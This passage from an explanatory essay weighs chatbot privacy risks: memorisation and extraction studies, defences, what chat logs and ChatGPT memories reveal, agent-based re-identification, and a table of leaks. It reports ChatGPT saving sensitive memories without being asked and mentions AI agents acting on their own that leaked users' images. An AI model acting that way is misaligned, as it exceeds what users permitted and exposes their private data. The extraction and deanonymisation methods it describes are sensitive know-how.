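Their most worrying result concerns rare details. In 20 of 2,000 training examples, they asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. The models memorised these numbers far more strongly than models trained on those 20 examples alone. The ordinary examples kept improving the model's overall score, so training continued, and each extra pass exposed the model to the 20 numbers again.

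### The dilution argument

People who think extraction is unlikely often point to the size of the training data. In *AI Data Privacy Myths Debunked*, Penn imagines someone giving a chatbot an unpublished 75,000-word manuscript. Penn puts the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about ten trillion words and compares the manuscript to a bucket of sand in the Sahara. The manuscript's share would be 7.5 parts in a billion, a tenth of the percentage Penn prints, which strengthens the argument. Penn thinks a competitor who tried to extract the manuscript would probably get "plausible lies instead", but still advises against giving confidential material to public AI systems.

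Even a share this small does not prevent extraction. A model doesn't store a little of everything in proportion, because training adjusts the weights most where the model predicts badly. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model produced the next 50 exactly in about half the cases. Each passage made up about half a part in a billion of the training data (roughly 400 characters in about 800 gigabytes), a fifteenth of the manuscript's share. The passages came from a benchmark whose organisers chose text that was relatively easy to extract, so half is not the rate for ordinary text.

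Also, if a provider uses chats for fine-tuning, the relevant total is the size of the fine-tuning set, which is far smaller than the ten trillion words. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, ten copies of a secret made up about one in 8,000 examples.

Extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. Szep and colleagues succeeded much more often when they supplied 50 tokens of the original text instead of 25. A coworker who knows the worker's name and employer has a better chance than a stranger, but is still unlikely to know the exact words that came before "lithium". The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models usually memorise more of the web text they first train on, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped fine-tuning at the right moment.

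A text repeated a given number of times is somewhat less likely to be memorised in a larger training collection. *Hubble* (2025) planted test texts a known number of times in collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in controlled studies of this kind, memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole collection.

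Sampling probably protects a ChatGPT user more than dilution does. Suppose the worker mentions the lithium and the employer in twelve chats, and a provider picks one chat in a hundred at random for training. In the most vulnerable models, extraction became common at roughly five copies, and the chance that five or more of the twelve chats are picked is about one in 13 million. OpenAI used only a subset of chats and has not published its sampling rate.

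The risk is higher for a bot that a clinic, bank or employer fine-tunes on a few thousand of its own records, because the data set is small, the same customer may appear many times, and the people who query the bot may know a lot about other people in the data. The extraction experiments are better evidence about these smaller systems than about ChatGPT, which people who worry about extraction usually have in mind.

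### Looking for a real case

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a major provider's chatbot revealed one user's private chat to another because it had trained on that chat. The most commonly cited incident is from 2023, when Samsung employees put confidential material into ChatGPT. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists this among recent incidents as employees leaking proprietary data, but does not report that any of it came out to another user. Samsung lost control of the material once it was on OpenAI's servers, so the incident supports fears about stored chats, not about models revealing their training data.

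Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises a report in *Science* on two newer suspicions, both from scientists. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have contributed. OpenAI investigated and said their recent activity could not have influenced the model or the result. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre had shared unpublished drafts with Claude before Anthropic announced a new enzyme system similar to those his group studied. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts. As summarised, this reply goes further than Anthropic's current consumer terms, so it may have referred to a particular model or account. Neither scientist claimed to have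 proof, and outsiders cannot check either company's answer.

The closest precedent is Iruda, a chatbot that the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab built from private messages people had submitted to another of the company's apps. In early 2021 users noticed that its replies included what looked like real people's names and addresses. Iruda largely chose its replies from a stored collection of those messages, so this was closer to a leaked database than to extraction from a model's weights, though the difference would have mattered little to the people whose words reached strangers.

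Other incidents that sound like extraction, such as the 2023 bug that exposed chat titles, had different causes. In 2026, AI agents acting on their own leaked users' pictures, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026).

Researchers search these services for memorised text, so frequent extraction of private chats would probably have come to light. Rare cases might go unnoticed, because chatbots often invent plausible details. A user who receives a stranger's phone number can't tell whether it is real, and the stranger never hears about it.

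### Filters, deduplication and noise

Providers can reduce the risk by removing personal details before training. Zhao and colleagues, who work at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, tested this on 5,000 synthetic medical records. They added 100 invented patients, each of whom took a drug with a made-up name, such as "Mabsartinib". OpenAI's filter replaced names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders but left the drug names in. Models trained on the filtered records generally memorised the drug names about as well as models trained on the originals. The Canadian regulators had found the same weakness in OpenAI's earlier filtering of chats. Leaking a drug name does less harm if the patient's name isn't attached, although other details in the same text may still identify the person.

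Rewriting the records worked better. The researchers used another model to replace any rare detail that could identify a patient with a plausible fictional one. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, leakage stayed low even for secrets that appeared 64 times, and the resulting model was nearly as capable as one trained on the real records. The method has no mathematical guarantee, and the provider has to pay to run every record through a second model.

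Deduplication, or removing repeated text from the training data, cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold in an experiment by Katherine Lee and colleagues, cited in *Merlin* (2026). It takes few resources, but it misses paraphrases, and near-copies add to memorisation at about 80% of the rate of exact ones. People who mention the same illness in many chats rarely use identical words, so deduplication can miss those repeats.

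Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a formal guarantee. A training method is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. The usual method limits how far any one example can move the weights, then adds random noise to each weight update. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and recovered none of their secrets in 9,600 attempts, even with 50 copies of a secret.

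The noise protected the repeated secrets better than the mathematical guarantee requires, so that protection may not always hold. With ε = 5, the guarantee allows a single record to make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely. Fifty copies of a secret multiply ε by 50, which leaves no useful limit. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise was unreliable. With ten copies of a secret, it reduced extraction from LLaMA-3.2-1B from 64.4% to almost nothing, but with 50 copies every secret was extracted.

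The noise added for differential privacy makes models worse. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.47, where guessing among the three answers would score about 0.33. A larger Google model's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.74. In the hospital study, differential privacy cut the looser count of leaked names by more than 60%, but training became unstable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy erased most of the model's gains from fine-tuning.

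Their own defence, TRAP, uses the comparison between two models described above. It penalises the model whenever it gives a token a much higher probability than a model trained on the other half of the data does, so the penalty falls mainly on what the model has learned from one particular record. In tests on models of up to eight billion weights, TRAP brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of quality. They did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the defence, and each finished model learns from only half the data.

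Stopping training as soon as the model no longer improves on new text prevents much of the memorisation without making the model worse, though it helps least with rare details. Keeping a detail out of training protects it better than blocking it in a finished model's output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, fine-tuned models that had mostly stopped revealing email addresses they had once learned, and recovered 6 to 21 percentage points more of them without using any of the real addresses.

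Outsiders know little about which of these defences providers apply to chats. As far as the Canadian report shows, OpenAI has not used differential privacy.

### Where the research has gone

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong risk. They collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 sort them by the kind of incident they addressed, checking a sample of 50 by hand. Of these papers, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 43.6% with the exposure of whole chats, through breaches or terms that users had not really understood. Only 5.8% dealt with working out private facts about people from ordinary text or photos, 2.0% with leaks through AI agents and the documents they read, and 0.2% with compiling scattered public information about someone.

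They call word-for-word repetition of web text an overrated threat, because most of it is public and big models see each passage only a few times. They take fine-tuning more seriously, since it can involve users' own data and uses smaller datasets, repeated more often. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. Their main complaint about the second group of papers is that most offer cryptography and decentralised computing, while providers keep collecting chats centrally under terms few people read.

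The survey probably exaggerates the neglect. It covered conferences on machine learning, language processing and security, but left out those on human-computer interaction and law, where much of the work on consent appears. Researchers also have good reason to study memorisation, since they can do so without a company's permission. They can download a model, plant a secret in it and count how often the model outputs it. They have no comparable way to test whether a provider's staff open chats they should not.

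## What stored chats reveal about the person who wrote them

A stranger is unlikely to extract someone's words from a model's weights, but the provider's chat log contains them in full. The damage a leak or court order could do depends largely on what people have typed, which is the s in the formula N × p × s. Companies seldom let outsiders study their logs, so researchers have mostly used chats that users chose to share.

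### What people type

The WildChat project gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, ran a commercial detector of identifying details on 5,000 of these conversations. It flagged something in more than 70% of them, mostly names of people and organisations, although WildChat's curators had already used software to remove such details. The 70% figure exaggerates the danger, because some of the names may belong to invented characters and the detector misclassified bits of program code as web addresses.

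The detector also missed sensitive subjects that involve no name or number, such as sexual preferences or drug habits, which came up in almost 15% of the conversations. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

People who wanted privacy may have avoided WildChat, so later studies use complete histories that people export from their own ChatGPT accounts and donate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which covers 825,000 interactions from 300 donors, reports personal data in 35% of conversations and in 51% of those about health. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) covers more than 1,000 donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, classified 1.24 million messages for the study and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The table lists some of the 20 types of personal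 information.

| Type of information | Share of flagged messages | Per 1,000 messages of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 87 |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 65 |
| Mood and personality | 11.6% | 40 |
| Location and movements | 11.0% | 38 |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 20 |
| Family and relationships | 4.0% | 14 |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 13 |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 6 |
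| Political views | 1.5% | 5 |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 5 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | 0.4 |

These counts are probably too high. The researchers' prompt told the model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless the message clearly showed otherwise, so a question about loans asked for a school essay could count as a disclosure. *Bowling with ChatGPT* puts the share of individual exchanges with personal data at 22%. Still, the 1.9% for credentials comes to about 8,000 messages, and a thief can use a working password immediately.

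Estimates of how often chats contain health data depend heavily on how it is defined. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 conversations from the same donors. They counted diet, exercise and even a person's age or job when the user mentioned it as background to a health question. About 1.7% of all conversations disclosed something stigmatised, such as mental illness, reproductive health, HIV or drug use. The researchers rated 3.6% of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, usually because the conversation combined a condition with identifying details or a place of treatment.

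A thief who stole one random chat would therefore probably learn nothing embarrassing, but one who stole a whole account might. The median donor had 75 conversations. If 3.6% of those were high-risk, that would be two or three, though in practice some people have many and others none.

Some people tell chatbots things they find hard to tell other people. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had typed fears into ChatGPT that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend". Conversations that users of companion chatbots donated for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) covered trauma, self-hatred, addiction and neglect by parents. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found an average of about nine personal attributes in each real conversation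 about mental health. Models playing distressed patients mention their symptoms more readily than real people do, but real people reveal more about their sex, age and education, which help to identify them.

### What ChatGPT writes down

A nosy partner with access to an account could start with its saved memories, which are much quicker to read than the full chat log. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (ACM Web Conference, 2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues examined these memories in the donated histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, a third of them American and most of the others European. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the users, an average of about 32 each.

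To see who had initiated each note, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "store". Only 84 messages contained such a word, so ChatGPT had apparently created 96% of the notes without an explicit request. The search would miss gentler hints such as "keep in mind", but Zaman and Hoque found a figure of 95% across 7,051 notes, using a search that allowed for misspellings and covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. OpenAI's help page warned that ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted, but the company's 2026 announcement describes the original feature as relying mostly on strong cues from the user. That description is hard to reconcile with either study.

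Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the notes using definitions from the GDPR. It classed 28% as containing personal data, most often names and details of economic or social identity. It put 7% in the law's special categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. About a third of participants had a note about their health. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. But 7% of the 2,050 notes is about 143, and users had explicitly asked for only 84 notes of any kind. If the labels are right, ChatGPT must have saved at least 59 sensitive notes without an explicit request. Two of the researchers checked 100 notes by hand and agreed with the model 74% of the time, so the labels are only roughly right.

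The finding that 52% of ChatGPT's notes contain psychological information relies on a scheme from psychology that covers beliefs, emotions, intentions and other mental states. Nearly three quarters of these notes recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal, rather than a diagnosis. Only about one in 14 recorded an emotion, such as a user's loneliness despite having friends and family.

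The notes were also fairly accurate. GPT-4o judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased something in the user's history and that another 14% followed logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though GPT-4o did not have access to uploaded files that may have explained some of them. Someone who asked for bands like Nirvana got a note saying they liked Nirvana. The same kind of inference could do harm if someone asked about a relative's disease and the note recorded it as their own.

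Zaman and Hoque argue that memory makes disclosures more dangerous by turning a passing symptom into a permanent trait. One note, for example, recorded a cough and a low evening fever as a continuing condition. But their totals don't show that ChatGPT selects the riskiest material. They rated 3.6% of the notes as high or extreme risk, the same share as conversations, and symptoms made up 4% of the health notes but 16% of the health conversations. The stronger reason for concern is that a snoop can read 32 short notes in a few minutes.

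Neither team studied the 2026 version of memory, but Dash and colleagues tested what broader note-taking might produce. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's notes and ran them on every message. The share of notes with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

### Working out what the user left unsaid

People also reveal things without stating them. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which donors declared their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, then asked Llama to guess their age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1 using weighted F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of people in each group that the model correctly identified.

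Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For most users, the first 5% of the history was enough to predict country and gender. Language made country easier to predict, because a person who writes in Portuguese is more likely to be Brazilian than Indian, Nigerian or Pakistani.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about software or finance. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A company that used such guesses to target offers would know much about typical users but be confidently wrong about many others. The people it misjudged would keep more of their privacy but could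 lose out if, for instance, a lender or recruiter relied on the guesses.

Other researchers have used a system called AutoProfiler to extract personal attributes from public posts with 85–92% accuracy, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Health conditions are often easy to infer. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so anyone who reads the warehouse worker's question can guess a diagnosis the worker never mentioned.

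### What removing names protects

Providers and researchers usually de-identify chat logs before sharing them, as OpenAI did with the 20 million it had to hand over in the *New York Times* case. Suppose the worker had typed this: "I'm Dana Ruiz and I drive a forklift on nights at Halloway Foods in Toledo. My psychiatrist put me on lithium in March. Will Friday's drug test pick it up? I can't lose this job with twins due next month, and the union branch has only just elected me treasurer."

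A typical filter would replace the name, the company and the city with placeholders. That gives Dana some protection. Nobody can find the message by searching for "Dana Ruiz", and a contractor who reads hundreds of chats a day can't easily tell whose it is. A criminal with a million such messages would find it hard to blackmail the people who wrote them.

A coworker, though, would recognise Dana immediately, and a stranger could narrow down who Dana is. Suppose 200,000 people in the country drive forklifts at night, one in 100 of them is expecting a child soon and one pregnancy in 60 is twins. About 33 people would fit all three details. Very few of them are likely to have just become treasurer of a union branch, and the branch may well have announced the election online. None of these facts is secret or identifying by itself, so a filter that looks for names, numbers and addresses leaves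 them all in place. Removing them would protect Dana better, but it would make the message much less useful to anyone studying it.

### Putting a name back

In 2006, reporters identified an AOL user from her searches by hand. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do similar work, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and account handles, then gave an agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

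The researchers then built a system that works in stages, so that they could measure how well it identifies people in larger groups. One model summarises each person's writing. The system converts the summaries to lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and finds the 100 nearest candidates. A second model picks the most likely match, and a third checks it and gives a confidence score, so that the system can withhold uncertain answers. The researchers used it to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. When set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45% of them. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

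The system's success rate fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. When it was set so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimate that it would find about 45% among a million.

These results probably overstate the danger to people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not being careful, and may have written freely about employers and projects. An attacker also needs something to match against. Lermen and colleagues tried a more realistic case, using partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of an AI system interviewing 125 scientists about their work. They selected 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and their agent appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly. An earlier attempt, *Agentic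 LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), identified six of 24. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them. Scientists are also unusually easy targets because they publish papers about the same projects they discuss.

People are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, Lermen and colleagues identified 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both sets of posts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This suggests that a single de-identified chat is fairly safe, but that hundreds of chats grouped under one user number, as AOL grouped searches, are not.

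Splitting up a user's chats may not be enough, however. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider that holds a person's named chats could recognise their later anonymous ones. Some services promise this kind of anonymity by forwarding users' messages to the provider without their account details. The researchers looked for the earlier conversations most similar to each anonymous one. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the people who used coding agents and about 10% of WildChat's users. Random guessing would have done so for no more than 5% and 1%, respectively.

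In both cases the researchers allowed the method to falsely match up to 10% of people who had no earlier chats on file. If half of an anonymous service's users had earlier chats on file, about half of the names the method gave to ordinary chat users would be wrong. The coding result rests on only about 30 users, who tend to return to the same project. Rewriting the messages to disguise style and remove names did little to prevent matches, because the method relies mainly on subject matter.

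An attacker would pay roughly $100,000 to $400,000, at Lermen and colleagues' prices, to try to identify 100,000 people from stolen de-identified logs, and would fail with many of them. A government could easily afford that. A jealous former partner needs to identify only one person, already knows most of the facts and may not need software.

### What a chat adds to a search history

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that a chat log may add little to what a company or a thief can already learn about someone. Google has held people's searches for decades, an email account contains receipts, appointments and quarrels, and phones record where their owners sleep. Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Another classic result is that postcode, date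 of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

Zaman and Garimella tested part of this argument on 212 Indian donors who also shared their Google and YouTube histories. Llama guessed the same facts from each source. The table compares ChatGPT's weighted F1 score with the best score from the other sources, which always came from searches rather than from the videos people watched.

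| What the model guessed | ChatGPT | Best of the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 (YouTube searches) |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 (Google searches) |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 (YouTube searches) |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 (Google searches) |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 (Google searches) |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.52 | 0.46 (Google searches) |

ChatGPT logs were best for predicting age, education and voting, and search histories were best for gender, religion and income. The differences are mostly modest. The gender scores are also less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 donors were men and guessing "male" every time would have scored 0.74. The sceptics are largely right that chat logs reveal about as much as search histories when the aim is to sort people into the broad groups that advertisers use.

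But people worry more about exposing specific personal details than about revealing which broad groups they belong to. A search for "lithium drug test" might come from a worried patient, a nurse or a novelist, but Dana's message makes clear that Dana is the patient and includes the month treatment began and the reason the test matters. Chats also contain first drafts of resignation letters and complaints about spouses, which people may never have sent to anyone. They often expose other people as well. In the WildChat sample, the detector flagged identifying details in 48% of translation requests, and users pasted in work emails with the names of colleagues, who had no say in it.

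A chat log also adds another copy of personal information. If a phone company already has records of someone's movements and a search engine has records of their symptoms, the chatbot company becomes a third that can suffer a breach or receive a court order. The sceptics' comparison with older data also gives reason for concern, because cheap AI analysis makes old search logs and emails easier to exploit. The added harm of a leaked chat is therefore largest for people who have told a chatbot something that appears nowhere else, and close to zero for those who use it only for tasks like converting recipes.

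Users can reduce the severity themselves, at least for simple questions. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword messages so that they no longer describe the writer. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test of 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in ten of the reworded questions still got a useful answer. Dana could have asked whether workplace drug tests detect lithium without mentioning the psychiatrist, the twins or the employer. Rewording works less well for someone who wants advice about a marriage, because the advice depends on the personal details.

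## Leaks, public links and human readers

Dana's message could do real damage if it reached the wrong person, but whether that fear is proportionate also depends on how often chats are exposed. Since 2023, strangers have been able to read hundreds of thousands of chatbot conversations, most of which became public through a share button or a storage system left open. None of the cases in the table involved hackers copying the main store of chats at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

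| When | What outsiders could see | Known scale | How long | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Titles of other people's ChatGPT chats, and some payment details | Payment details of up to 1.2% of active Plus subscribers | Nine hours for payment details | OpenAI's servers and an open-source library |
| 2023 | Shared Bard chats in Google's search results | Unknown | Until Google removed them that year | Sharing setting |
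| January 2025 | DeepSeek's chat logs and passwords for software | Over a million log lines | Unknown | DeepSeek |
| 2025 | Meta AI chats in a public feed | Unknown | Sharing still worked this way in August 2025 | Confusing setting |
| Summer 2025 | Shared ChatGPT chats in search results | Nearly 100,000 chats | Until August, though copies remain | Confusing setting |
| August 2025 | Shared Grok chats in search results | Over 370,000 chats | Unknown | Setting with no warning |
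| November 2025 | Names, email addresses and rough locations of some OpenAI customers, but no chats | Not disclosed | Thieves copied the data | Supplier |
| May 2026 | Chat titles and prompts sent to trackers | 21 of 42 chatbot sites tested | Ongoing when tested | The sites and their trackers |
| July 2026 | Shared Claude chats in search results | Unknown | Many links still worked afterwards | Sharing setting |
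| July to November 2026 | Prompts at three companies that run AI models | Unknown | Unknown | The three companies |
| October 2026 | Chats and files from the app 302.ai | Over 144,000 chat logs | Unknown | Third-party app |

### Bugs and open databases

ChatGPT's servers keep frequently used information in a fast temporary store to avoid searching the main database for every request. According to OpenAI's account of the 2023 bug, requests took turns using the same connections to this store. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could pick it up. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data looked valid and ChatGPT displayed it. The flaw was in an open-source library, and it began to expose people's data on 20 March 2023, when a change OpenAI made to its own server caused a jump in cancelled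 requests.

Some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' chats, and possibly the first message of a stranger's new chat. Some Plus subscribers could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and the last four digits of a card number. OpenAI believed that very few people's payment details had been revealed, because the other subscriber had to open a particular page or a misdirected email during a nine-hour period. The company took ChatGPT offline, notified the people affected and published the cause within the week. A chat title such as "Lithium and drug tests" does little harm unless it appears with the user's name.

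In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz took only a few minutes to find a database that DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, had left open to the internet without a password. A log of more than a million lines, going back to 6 January, contained plain-text chats and secret keys, and any visitor could run any command on the database. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz alerted the company. Fortune (2025) reported the discovery that same week.

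One conversation can generate many log lines, so a million lines does not mean a million chats. Wiz limited its queries for ethical reasons, so it did not count the people affected. Anyone with the same skills could have found the database as quickly.

In October 2026 security researchers at Parameter Labs found a flaw in ChatGPT that could have exposed all of a user's private chats, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). An attacker could publish a shared chat containing a chart and send someone the link. To draw the chart, ChatGPT loaded a mathematical keyboard that accepted commands without proper checks. The attacker's code could then run as if the victim had written it, copy the chats and act through the account. The researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI rated it critical three days later, fixed it by 26 October and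 paid them $5,000. They had tested it only on their own accounts, so it is a near miss and does not appear in the table.

### The share button

Pressing "share" in a chatbot creates a copy of the conversation at its own web address, which the user can send to a friend. Anyone who has the address can read the copy. If a search engine finds the address, the copy can appear in its results.

ChatGPT users had to choose to make a shared chat discoverable, and a note warned them that it could appear in search results. Many seem to have missed or misunderstood the note. Early reports in 2025 counted about 4,500 chats on Google. A researcher then collected nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. The chats included what appeared to be confidential contracts and people's relationship problems, as well as many requests for LinkedIn posts.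 Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, reported that the company was removing the option that August. OpenAI admitted that it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

Elon Musk used the episode to promote Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Weeks later, journalists found more than 370,000 Grok chats in search results. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reports that they included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. xAI had automatically published the links on Grok's website without warning users. Forbes contacted two of the affected users, and neither had known their chats were public. Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT but several times as many exposed chats, which suggests that even a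 poor warning prevents many accidents. The comparison is rough because the two counts came from different searches.

Meta's AI app had a share feature that posted chats to a public feed called Discover, and many people did not realise they were publishing anything.

Anthropic had the same trouble in July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum discovered that a certain search phrase brought up a long list of shared Claude chats. According to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026), the results reportedly included names, addresses and keys that a thief could use to empty cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats, that nobody can guess the links and that users choose what to share. This fairly describes the feature, but someone who sends a link to one colleague does not expect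 Google to have it as well. It was at least the second such episode for Claude, after one in 2025. The search phrase soon stopped working on Google, though many of the links still opened.

Removing a chat from Google's search results does not delete copies saved elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes more than 100,000 ChatGPT chats that remained on the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, after OpenAI had cleared them from search results. The Archive said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude them, but that OpenAI had not made one. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found shared chats from several companies' chatbots on the Archive.

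Shared links account for most of the chats known to have become public, and for five of the eleven rows in the table. They are also the easiest exposure to avoid, since none of these cases could have revealed the lithium if Dana never pressed "share".

### Suppliers, middlemen and trackers

A user's data can leak from companies that the user has never heard of. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics firm, to measure how people used the website for its API customers. In November 2025 criminals used deceptive text messages to break into Mixpanel and copied customer data, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*. The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details but no chats, passwords or payment details, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI received the stolen data set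 on 25 November, announced the theft the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. In December it clarified that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected, including some who had only contacted its help centre. The main danger to them is a convincing fake email that appears to come from OpenAI.

Apps built on other companies' models can store users' chats. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, which sells access to many companies' models through one service, had left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to anyone. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) gives a total of 17.6 million files. More than 144,000 were chat logs containing personal information, and others were customer support logs for a sex doll business. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, also mentions business documents. Nobody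 has confirmed that a criminal found the files before Cybernews did.

The best evidence about unreported leaks comes from an experiment by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos. From July to November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to services that power other companies' AI tools, with a fake secret hidden in each prompt. The secrets included keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code (Faisal 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Moore sent each secret once, to a single provider, and controlled the systems it appeared to unlock, so if anyone tried a secret, he would know which provider had leaked it.

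Attackers tried secrets that they could only have obtained from three of the providers, which had not known about the breaches. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that thieves tested the stolen Amazon keys within hours. Moore (2026) also found in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that some services ignored customers' zero data retention settings. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, has since removed three of them, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

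Dragos sells security services and McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that finds leaked secrets, so both have reasons to stress the danger. The design is still strong, because an attacker can't guess a unique key. But it undercounts theft, because it catches only thieves who try to use what they steal. A thief who reads that someone takes lithium has nothing to log in to and would leave no trace. The results apply most directly to apps that buy their computing from such companies, and much less to people who type into ChatGPT's website.

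Some chatbot websites also leak chat content to outside trackers. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 sites in May 2026, 25 for general use and 17 for health, law or education. On the general sites they opened new accounts, asked about the weather and then for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and recorded everything the browser sent out. On 21 of the 42 sites, outside trackers received the titles of the conversations, and on nine they received the user's prompts word for word. Of the 13 general sites that passed on chat content, 11 also passed on the user's email address.

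The researchers think most of this is inadvertent. A tracker collects the title of whatever page a visitor has open, such as a headline on a news site. A chatbot writes a title that summarises the user's question, so the tracker collects that too. An analytics company could therefore receive Dana's email address along with "Lithium and workplace drug test".

This exposure can happen without any mistake by the user, and it could reach most people who use an affected site. But the data goes to a company's server, and the researchers did not find out what the trackers did with it. The researchers also accepted every cookie request, so people who refuse cookies may give away less. Recent class actions accuse OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, of passing on conversations in this way.

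Some leaks start on the user's own computer. Bekos and colleagues cite a report on malicious browser extensions that copied conversations from ten AI services. Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 225,000 OpenAI logins for sale on criminal markets. Criminals usually gather such logins with malicious software on people's own devices, so better security at OpenAI would not have kept the passwords safe. A working login gives access to the entire account, including saved memories.

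### The people who read chats on purpose

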